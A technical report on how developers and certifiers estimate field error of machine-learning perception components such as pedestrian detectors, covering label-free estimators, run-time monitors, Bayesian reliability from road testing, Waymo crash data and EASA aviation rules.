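In the test, the detector misses 10 of every 50 people, or 20%. The unlabelled images from the field are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift, but the two imply different miss rates. Under covariate shift, half the dark shapes are still people, so the detector misses 10 of every 30 people, or 33%. Under label shift, one person in five still appears as a dark shape, so it misses 5 of every 25, or 20%.

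According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), label-free methods commonly assume covariate shift, but a change in the population and a fault in the data can happen together. For example, a car might start driving more at night in the same month its lens gets dirty.

### Averaging the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average score, and the assumption behind it is calibration in the field: of all the answers with a score of s, a share s must be right. If that holds for every s, averaging over all the answers gives

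accuracy in use = average of P(right | score) = average score

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that the estimate is then unbiased and derived confidence intervals for it. If the answers are also independent, the number of right answers follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is like the binomial except that each answer has its own probability of being right, and its variance is Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). For 500 answers that all score 0.9, the expected number right is 450 with a standard deviation of 6.7, so the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%. When Kivimäki and colleagues simulated scores that were calibrated by construction, the intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as they should.

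They then tried seven kinds of classifier on artificial data with two features. They calibrated the scores on ordinary data and gradually added harder cases, in batches of 500. When a straight line separated the two classes, the estimate was off by 1.3 percentage points on average. When the boundary was curved, it was off by 4.2 points on average, mostly because of two simple classifiers that could not follow the curve. One of these, logistic regression, had almost perfectly calibrated scores before the shift, but its accuracy then fell from 80% to 52% and the estimate was off by 27 points. Across all the models, the error of the estimate rose and fell almost exactly with the calibration error, so the method is reliable only if the scores stay calibrated as the data change.

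Models' confidence scores often stop matching their accuracy when conditions change. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that radar detectors tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar echoes, so their average confidence gives too optimistic an estimate of accuracy. They instead estimate error from the distance between the detector's outputs in the field and the mix of classes in the training data. This catches a detector that starts calling everything clutter, but it relies on the real mix staying roughly the same. If half the training examples contained a target and only 5% of field echoes do, a perfect detector would get an estimated error of 45%.

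Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that unequal class sizes also make overconfidence worse, and they calibrate each class separately. This makes sense for recall, which concerns only one class. But when a pedestrian detector misses someone, it often draws no box, so there is no score to include. The average score of the boxes it does draw estimates the fraction that are correct, which is precision rather than recall.

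Even with a score for every pedestrian, the example claim would require scores accurate to one part in a million. Kivimäki and colleagues calibrated on 25,000 examples with isotonic regression, which groups examples with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its group. If the detector made no mistakes on 25,000 examples, isotonic regression would set every score to exactly 1, and the estimated field error would be zero.

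### Counting low scores

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the scores only to rank answers. The developers measure the error on labelled data, say 4%, and set a threshold so that 4% of those examples score below it. In use, they measure the share of inputs that score below the same threshold. If 11% do, the estimated error is 11%.

ATC does not need the scores to be calibrated probabilities, but it assumes that the share of low scores keeps matching the share of errors. An error made with high confidence does not change the count of low scores. In the experiments by Kivimäki and colleagues, ATC was usually less accurate than the average score. With the straight boundary, it did worst on a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose scores can take only a few values, and its estimate there was wrong by up to 28 points. With the curved boundary, its estimate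 for logistic regression was wrong by up to 65 points.

For the example claim, the threshold would have to separate one pedestrian from the other 999,999, so it would depend on a single low score. Even with no shift, the share of field pedestrians scoring below the lowest of a million test scores is between 5×10⁻⁸ and 3×10⁻⁶ in nine tests out of ten. ATC's error estimates could therefore differ sixtyfold between two equally good tests of the same detector.

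### Looking for the worst plausible truth

Another approach is to train a second model and count how often the two disagree. Zang and colleagues point out that models with the same training data and design often make the same mistakes, which do not show up as disagreements.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train the second model, which they call a critic, to disagree on purpose. The method starts from an identity. A model's error is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels, so

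field error = test error + (disagreement with the truth in use − disagreement with the truth in the test)

Nobody knows the truth in use. The critic stands in for it, and its training rewards it for agreeing with the model on the test source and disagreeing with it on the unlabelled field data. If even the most hostile critic can disagree on only 10% more of the field data than of the test data, the true labels probably do no worse. With n labelled test examples, m unlabelled field examples and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, this gives

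field error ≤ test error + critic's extra disagreement + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

Rosenfeld and Garg call the bound "almost" provable because it assumes that the model's disagreement with the true labels increases from test to field by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Developers cannot check this without field labels. The critic is restricted to a linear function of the network's internal features or outputs. If it could be any function, it could agree with the model on every test image and disagree on every field image, and the bound would be useless. The restriction also limits what the critic can detect. If the network's features for a crouching person are the same as for an empty kerb, the critic cannot tell them apart either.

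They compared the bound with the confidence methods on 11 image datasets, including satellite pictures, tissue samples and everyday objects. An estimate is safe here if it is at least as high as the true error:

| Method | Safe estimates | Average error of the estimate | Safe estimates after domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points | 3% |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 points | 13% |
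| Critic using outputs | 99% | 14.9 points | 75% |
| Critic using features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% |

The first two methods are clearly optimistic, since an unbiased estimate would be too high about as often as too low. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the confidence methods overestimated accuracy most when the true accuracy was lowest. The critic is much safer but less precise. The last column covers models whose training made features from the two sources look alike. That training hides the differences the critic needs, and Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted that the bound might fail for these models.

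The sampling term alone rules out the method for the example claim. With a million examples from each source and δ = 0.05, the term is 2.7×10⁻³. Unlimited field images would lower it only to 2.4×10⁻³, because it also depends on the number of labelled test examples.

### Testing for a drop larger than a margin

Developers may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen too far. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test for this statistically. They take 12 signals from the model's outputs, such as the highest score and the gap between the top two, and use labelled data to fit a formula that predicts from these signals whether each answer is right. They average the predictions over the test data and over the unlabelled field data, then compare the two averages with a non-inferiority test, the kind used to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.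 The filter approves the model only if the test rules out a drop larger than a chosen margin. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

The guarantee requires the predictions to be calibrated on both sources, or the developers to know how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small field sample to measure this and adjusting the margin:

adjusted margin = margin + overestimate on test data − overestimate on field data

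Suppose the margin is 3 points and the formula overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test data and by 5 points in the field. The adjusted margin is then −1 point, so predicted field accuracy has to be at least 1 point higher than predicted test accuracy.

In nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use from satellite images, the model's accuracy dropped by more than 3 points about 8,400 times, and the filter never approved the model in those cases. It wrongly approved a few models with smaller drops. These results required no adjustment of the margin. The experiments reused three trained models and 46 groups of user images, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

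A rise in the miss rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ lowers recall by 0.0009 percentage points. The smallest drop that the filter always caught was over 3,000 times larger. Adjusting the margin finely enough to catch the smaller drop would take as many field labels as measuring the miss rate directly. Pouget and colleagues note that the filter concerns average performance and does not address safety-critical uses in which every case matters.

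### Counting unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use its flags to estimate how often unusual inputs occur, and combine that share with the model's accuracy on each kind of input. They first correct for the flagging detector's own errors:

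share of unusual inputs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of unusual inputs it catches − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier for unusual images catches 90% of them, wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and flags 13.5% of all images in use. The corrected share of unusual images is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 10%. If the pedestrian detector misses 4% of people in ordinary images and 20% in unusual ones, its estimated miss rate in use is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%.

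The method assumes that the detector flags inputs as accurately in use as in its own test, and that the model is about as accurate on unusual inputs in use as on the unusual examples its developers collected. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tried it on photographs of objects in different settings, two sets of images of office items, wildlife-camera pictures, and colonoscopy images of polyps. Its estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. The second assumption held well for the wildlife cameras, where the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 31% on both sets of unfamiliar images. It failed for the polyps, where the model was right on 71% and 74% of images from two new sources but only 33% of those from a third. When unusual inputs were rare, the method was usually no better than assuming that the ordinary test accuracy still applied.

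Certified systems would mostly operate where unusual inputs are rare. If the true share of unusual inputs is one in 10,000 and the developers' figure for the false-alarm rate is off by 0.1 percentage points, the corrected share is off by about 0.12 percentage points, or 12 times the true share.

### When a monitor misses

A car can also react to a flag at once, by slowing down or asking a person to take over. Engineers call a component that does this a run-time monitor. One kind checks whether the car is still inside its ODD, for instance whether fog has reduced visibility below a limit. Another kind, the out-of-distribution detector, checks whether the input resembles the training data. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn that some unusual inputs are safe and some ordinary ones are dangerous. For example,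 a pedestrian detector can miss someone on a clear day, and even a perfect fog monitor would not catch the error. Ferreira and colleagues advise judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches.

A monitor's own misses belong in the error budget. For encounters outside the ODD,

added miss rate = share of encounters outside the ODD × share of those the monitor overlooks × detector's miss rate in the overlooked ones

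If one encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog, the monitor fails to flag 1% of these, and the detector then misses 10% of people, the unflagged fog encounters add 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ to the miss rate, which equals the whole miss rate in the example claim. If the monitor failed to flag 10% of the fog encounters, they would add 10⁻⁵. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues score their detectors of unusual inputs by averaging the share of unusual inputs caught and the share of ordinary inputs passed. The best scored about 0.9 on three datasets, but 0.75 on the polyps and 0.61 on one set of office items.

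The last factor needs care, because the monitor and the detector often use the same camera. Patchy fog that the monitor fails to flag may hide half the pedestrians rather than a tenth, which would raise the added miss rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶. To measure this factor, the developers need labelled encounters that the monitor did not flag, and a good monitor leaves few of them.

The formula also counts every flagged encounter as safe, which is true only if the warning leaves the car enough time to brake. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer encounters but raises more false alarms. At 60 encounters an hour, wrongly flagging 5% of them would make the car slow down for no reason three times an hour.

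### Estimates for each situation

The method in *CUBICS* keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions. It is not label-free, since someone or something has to establish whether the component succeeded or failed each time. The component can run in shadow mode, in which it processes real traffic without controlling the car. After r successes in n trials, the expected recall in a situation and the uncertainty attached to it are

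expected recall = (r + 1)/(n + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(n + 2)

A recent detector had a recall of 65.3% over all 24,650 people in the BDD100K validation images. Its recall was 65.0% in clear daylight and 58.1% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people, which gives an expected recall of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.083. Twenty-two people are too few to estimate recall precisely but enough to reveal a problem. If the 22 results were independent, a detector with a true recall of 65% would find 5 or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 tests.

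The car may also misidentify the situation it is in. *CUBICS* therefore divides each result among the possible situations according to how likely each one is. If the car estimates an 80% chance of rain, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. This works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose the car mistakes 1% of the clear-daylight results for fog at dawn or dusk. That adds about 42 people, mostly detected, to the original 22, and the expected recall in fog doubles to 51%. By the formula in *CUBICS*, the uncertainty also falls, from 0.083 to 0.030, although the paper reports that such mistakes increase it.

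Unlabelled data are much better for estimating how often each situation occurs. If a million recorded encounters are independent and 10% of them happen at night, the 95% margin of error on that share is 0.06 percentage points. The developers can put the share into Bishop and Povyakalo's formula together with the labelled test results for each situation, and update the bound when the mix of situations changes without labelling another image. This still assumes that the miss rate within each situation stays the same.

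### Spotting a rise after release

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to notice when a process changes. Engineers plot a figure for each batch and investigate if it is more than about three standard deviations from its usual value. For a machine-learning system, the figure can be the error rate if the batch is labelled, or the model's average confidence if it isn't.

Monitoring average confidence can catch large drops in accuracy early. Suppose a model's error rises from 4% to 11%, as the pedestrian detectors' miss rate did between day and night. In batches of 500 independent inputs with an average confidence of 96%, the standard deviation of the average is at most 0.9 points, so the alarm limit is no more than 2.6 points below normal. Even if the model is overconfident and its average confidence falls by only 4 points instead of 7, most batches will set off the alarm. An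 alarm can therefore be useful even when the error estimate behind it is poor. It is a reason to collect labels or restrict where the cars drive, but the lack of an alarm does not prove that the error is unchanged. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs may not affect performance, so retraining after every alarm would waste money.

These methods can't detect smaller rises. The estimates above are typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times the miss rate in the example claim. To notice a rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, the developers have to label a random sample of field encounters. By the rule of three, they need about 300,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss at the higher rate. A fleet of 100,000 city cars, each with one encounter a minute, collects that many in three minutes, or 5,000 hours of driving in total. Labelling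 them at the KITTI recheck's pace takes about 19,000 hours.

One miss would not show that the miss rate has risen either, because a detector whose rate is still 10⁻⁶ has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 300,000 encounters. A better rule is to label 630,000 encounters and raise an alarm if three or more are missed. This detects a rise to 10⁻⁵ with 95% probability and gives a false alarm less than 3% of the time.

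A second model or sensor can show developers which unlabelled data to check for errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes estimators that rely entirely on the outputs of the model under test, and adds a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, as another source of evidence. Developers could similarly label every encounter in which a larger model or a laser scanner reports a person that the detector did not. This should find misses much faster than random sampling. Developers would still need to label a random sample of the remaining encounters, because this method cannot find a person whom every system overlooks.

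## Using failure counts from operation

Developers can also count a fleet's failures in service. The count comes from actual conditions of use, so they don't need class shares or weights to interpret it, at least for the roads and seasons the cars have already driven in. But the failures a certifier cares about most are so rare that a fleet may run for years without one.

### How long failure-free operation has to last

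Two papers from 1993 worked out the limits of using failure counts for software whose failure could kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also tried extrapolating from the improvement seen as engineers fix one bug after another. For one experimental program, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken 340,000 years.

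Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. By their Bayesian calculation,

chance of lasting another t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is thus an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An observer must already have seen 10⁹ failure-free hours to expect an even chance of 10⁹ more.

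*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the classical rule of three to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles (3.0/(1.09×10⁻⁸)) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

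Measuring the death rate is even harder. The relative margin of error of a count x is about 1.96/√x, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human one.

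### Adding prior belief

The calculation behind the 275 million miles leaves out what an assessor knew about the car before it went on the road. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and updates it with the results. With few or no deaths to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

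Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) therefore use conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor states only a few limits on the prior, and the method finds the prior within those limits that gives the least confidence in the claim.

In their example, the claim is that the death rate is below the human rate p = 1.09×10⁻⁸ per mile. The developers aim for a rate ε a hundred times lower, and the assessor believes with probability θ that they have achieved it. If n miles pass without a death, the worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. Bayes' theorem then gives

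confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

For θ = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(2.11) = 0.747. Dividing by 1.08×10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. The table also applies the formula to a pedestrian detector with a required miss rate of 10⁻⁶ and a goal of 10⁻⁸:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles needed without a death | Encounters needed without a miss |
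|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none | none |

An assessor who is undecided about the goal needs almost exactly as many miles as the classical method requires, and one who is already 95% sure needs none. The saving of 206 million miles for an assessor who is 90% sure comes entirely from the prior, and it also depends on how ambitious the goal is. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the car's death rate is half the human rate, the requirement doubles to 137 million miles.

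A single death can reverse the advantage over the classical method. With a death on record, the worst prior is one in which a good car is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the claim. The answer therefore depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. By their formula, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 1.6 billion miles with one death, compared with 435 million by the classical method. Raising the lowest rate to 10⁻¹² reduces the required distance to 0.9 billion miles, although no road test could distinguish between the two rates.

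Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They think the problem of justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels now wanted is still unsolved. The test behind the example claim cannot justify such a belief about the detector, because one miss in a million supports 90% confidence only in a miss rate below 3.9×10⁻⁶, nearly 400 times the goal of 10⁻⁸.

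### When a clean record becomes suspicious

These calculations treat each mile or encounter as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to doubt this. Its model has two unknowns, the probability x that the system fails on a demand and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ = x, the tests are independent. If λ = 1, every result is the same as the one before, so the system passes every test with probability 1 − x, however many tests there are. For a system that fails on one demand in 1,000, that probability is 99.9%.

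Suppose the claim is a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, and the assessor starts out 63% confident in it, with a prior that averages 10⁻⁴. The assessor also gives a 5% chance that failures cluster. With one of the priors in the paper, the formula gives:

| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
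| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Confidence falls because even a good system has some failure rate, so it becomes less likely to keep a clean record as the tests go on. A bad system whose failures never appear is as likely to have a clean record after a million tests as after ten, so a long enough clean record fits the bad system better. Salako and Zhao give two ways this could happen in practice. The tests may be unusually easy, as when a taxi fleet stays in the depot during storms, or whatever is supposed to detect failures may not work, as when a log records only collisions.

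The fall to 17% is a worst case. It means that after a certain point the assessor learns more by checking whether the fleet would notice a failure than by adding miles, though it would be odd to conclude that the fleet should drive less. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the effect is much weaker if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults. An absence of faults is plausible for a simple shutdown system but hardly for a neural network that detects pedestrians.

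### Using safe operation to justify the next stretch

Operators often start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) worked out how much confidence this practice can justify. They made the claim easier to support by considering the chance of no mishap over a limited future period instead of a bound on the mishap rate.

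The assessor supplies one number, the prior probability P that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, the probability q of a mishap per trip could be anything. After a period without mishaps,

chance of no mishap in the next period = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future trips)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past trips)]

The method takes the value of q that makes this smallest. A large q would probably have caused a mishap already, and a tiny one would rarely cause any in the next period, so the worst value lies in between. The result depends only on P and on the ratio of future to past operation. For 95% confidence, Bishop and colleagues give these limits:

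| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further operation justified, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.04 |

With a prior of 92%, two months of safe operation by a pilot fleet justify another ten, which is five times as long. A growing fleet covers the justified distance sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, so the multiple in calendar time falls from 5 to √(5 + 1) − 1 = 1.45. A year without a mishap justifies about 17 more months. Five years without a mishap justify 7.2 more, or 5.8 if the factory's output doubles at that point.

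The argument fails after the first mishap, because the mishap shows that the system has a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for a few vehicles doing a limited job in a protected place such as a mine, and for the early months of use of a car sold to the public. They allow the assessor to replace the assumption of "no fault" with a failure rate that is negligible over the period.

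The mishap in such an argument has to be a collision or dangerous near miss by the whole car, not a missed pedestrian. If each car encountered one pedestrian a minute and had a miss rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundred city cars would fail to detect somebody about once a week. Nearly all the published data also concern collisions or dangerous near misses by the whole car.

### What driverless taxis have recorded

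Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compares its crashes with those of human drivers. In September 2026 it reported 271 million miles without a human driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). That is a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The September figure for serious crashes is a 95% reduction (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

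The previous update, from June, covered 220 million miles through March. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury. On its safety page, the company reports 47 fewer serious crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own study, which counted more kinds of crash. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

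These figures are enough to calculate approximate crash counts and 95% confidence intervals. For example, if 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes and Waymo had about 185.

| Kind of crash | Miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 271 million | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
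| Serious or fatal injury | 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Crashes in the insurance institute's study | 50 million | 203 | 64 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

The intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's own count. They treat the human baseline as exact and the crashes as independent.

Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians over the 220 million miles. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. The precision of such a percentage depends on the number of crashes it is based on. Seven pedestrian crashes instead of an expected 100 would give an interval for the reduction of 86% to 97%, whereas one instead of 14 would give 60% to almost 100%.

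Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes depends on the human baseline as much as on Waymo's own count, and the baseline is the first thing to check for anyone who disputes the figure. Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets in the areas it serves and includes crashes regardless of fault, which gives a baseline of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The national figure in Kalra and Paddock's report is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, only slightly above Waymo's own 0.68 injury crashes. But the national figure is a poor comparison for a city taxi because it includes motorways and rural roads, and it leaves out unreported injuries, which may be a quarter of the total.

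Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also argues that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Quartz reports analysts' concern that the taxis drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Results also differ by city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the insurance institute's overall finding.

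There is strong evidence that these taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of streets, since neither chance nor a modest error in the baseline could explain a fivefold difference. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if no one died and the cars stayed the same throughout. The calculation also uses the national death rate, which is the wrong baseline for city streets.

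### Why crashes do not reveal the miss rate

A low crash rate does not show that the car's pedestrian detector rarely misses anyone, because most misses may do no harm. Radar or a laser scanner may find the person. The planning software may already have slowed the car for a crossing, or the pedestrian may see the car and wait. Driving 271 million miles at 25 mph takes 10.8 million hours, which at one pedestrian encounter a minute means 650 million encounters. A detector with a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ would miss 650 people, and one with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ would miss 65,000. If one miss in 100 led to an injury with the first detector and one in 10,000 with the second, each would have 6.5 injury crashes.

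A crash can also happen without a miss, as when a car detects someone who runs out between parked vehicles but can't stop in time. To learn about the detector from crashes, investigators have to establish whether the camera software found the person in each crash, and then estimate how many misses ended harmlessly.

The taxi fleet's crash record therefore cannot be transferred to another car that uses the same detector. If a manufacturer buys the camera software but leaves out the laser scanner, the share of misses that cause harm may rise a hundredfold, and the fleet's crash statistics would not show this.

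Counting the misses themselves would avoid this problem, but the car often has no record of them. If it records only a share r of its misses, and none appears in n independent encounters, the bound becomes

miss rate ≤ 3.0/(n × r)

For a million encounters and r = 5%, that is 6×10⁻⁵ instead of 3×10⁻⁶. Developers can estimate r by comparing the log with a thorough check of a random sample, but they need many misses for a precise estimate.

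Human takeovers, or disengagements, are more frequent than crashes, and manufacturers testing in California have to report them. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's early testing and estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. They warn against using the disengagement rate to measure safety. The rate partly reflects how alert the human driver is and how much they trust the car. A company judged by it would also have a reason to discourage takeovers.

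### After a software update

An update can make old operating data irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, so confidence in the new version requires a long period of use in which the fix causes no failure. Zhao and colleagues explain that even after steady improvement, a model fitted to the trend cannot show that the latest change has broken the trend until the next failure occurs.

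IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, because a small change rarely ruins reliability. Their method applies the earlier evidence to a new situation if the assessor states how confident they are that it is no worse than the old one.

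Some changes support the claim better than others. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car, the new system should fail dangerously only where the old one did. The claim then holds whatever the old failure rate was, apart from a small chance that the monitor itself causes dangerous failures. Removing a known defect supports the claim less well, because a repair sometimes introduces a new defect. Retraining a neural network seems weaker still, because it can change the answer on any image, including those the old version got right.

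An assessor could use the record of past updates to decide how much confidence is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini judge development methods by the same formula that *CUBICS* uses for recall. Under that formula, eighteen successful updates out of eighteen would justify 95% confidence (19/20). But the assessor has to know that all eighteen succeeded, and confirming that an update has not raised the death rate could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

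### From one city to another

Salako and colleagues apply the same method to a car that has driven in City A and is about to start in City B. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the death rate in City B is below 10⁻⁸ per mile, and is 90% confident in advance, for each city, that it meets a goal of 10⁻¹⁰. Their formulas give the number of miles the car must still drive in City B without a death:

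| Miles in City A without a death | Needed in City B if 95% sure that B is no worse | Needed in City B if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75 million | 75 million |
| 100 million | 44 million | 88 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million | 188 million |

At 95%, the record from City A can reduce the required driving by more than three quarters, but at 80% it increases the requirement. Very long experience in City A is also counterproductive in both columns. Ten billion miles without a death suggest that City A is exceptionally safe for this car, perhaps because its streets are wide and dry. The assessor has not ruled out that the car is very safe in City A but too dangerous in City B, and every further mile without a death in City A only makes it more likely that the car is very safe there.

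This is a worst-case result, and a real assessor would probably know more about how the two cities are related. Salako and colleagues show that stronger forms of the claim reduce the problem. For instance, the assessor may be able to argue that City B is no worse than City A, however safe City A is. They also warn against choosing the form that gives the most favourable answer, since the choice has to follow from the evidence.

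A short record in the new city is weak evidence about serious crashes. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* reports that Waymo's taxis had covered 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026, with 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A human driver would probably cause at least one serious crash over that distance. If the expected number is one, a car as dangerous as a human driver still has a 37% chance of causing none.

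The same question arises within a single city as the seasons change. The five areas in Waymo's June figures are Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, none of which regularly has snow on the roads. Their record therefore provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. Before entering a city with snowy winters, an operator can collect data on driving in snow with a safety driver on board, or plan to keep the cars off the road when it snows.

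## Writing an error claim that a certifier can accept

An operator without evidence about snow can promise to keep its cars off snowy roads. The certifier must then decide whether the evidence for the remaining conditions is good enough. In most industries the rules for that decision are recent or unfinished, and none of the main ones prescribes a way to calculate field error from test error. They differ in whether developers must provide a number, follow a process or monitor the system after release.

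### Aviation

In March 2024, the European regulator EASA issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. According to its foreword, the objectives are usable but not definitive. EASA can still apply them to an individual aircraft project while it prepares formal rules.

As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, applicants have to choose performance metrics, check the model against them on independent data that reflect the conditions of use, and show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. Objective LM-04, which deals most directly with field error, calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning limits on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. It does not specify the size of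 the bounds or the method for deriving them, so an applicant could offer a VC bound or the much tighter binomial bound from a fresh test set.

Design assurance levels run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for failures that do not affect safety. EASA will at first accept no learned components at the two strictest levels, A and B. This excludes the functions that would need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and postpones the hardest quantitative question.

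The formal rules are at an early stage. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to respond to them, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual fields of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not appeared by September. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with nobody present.

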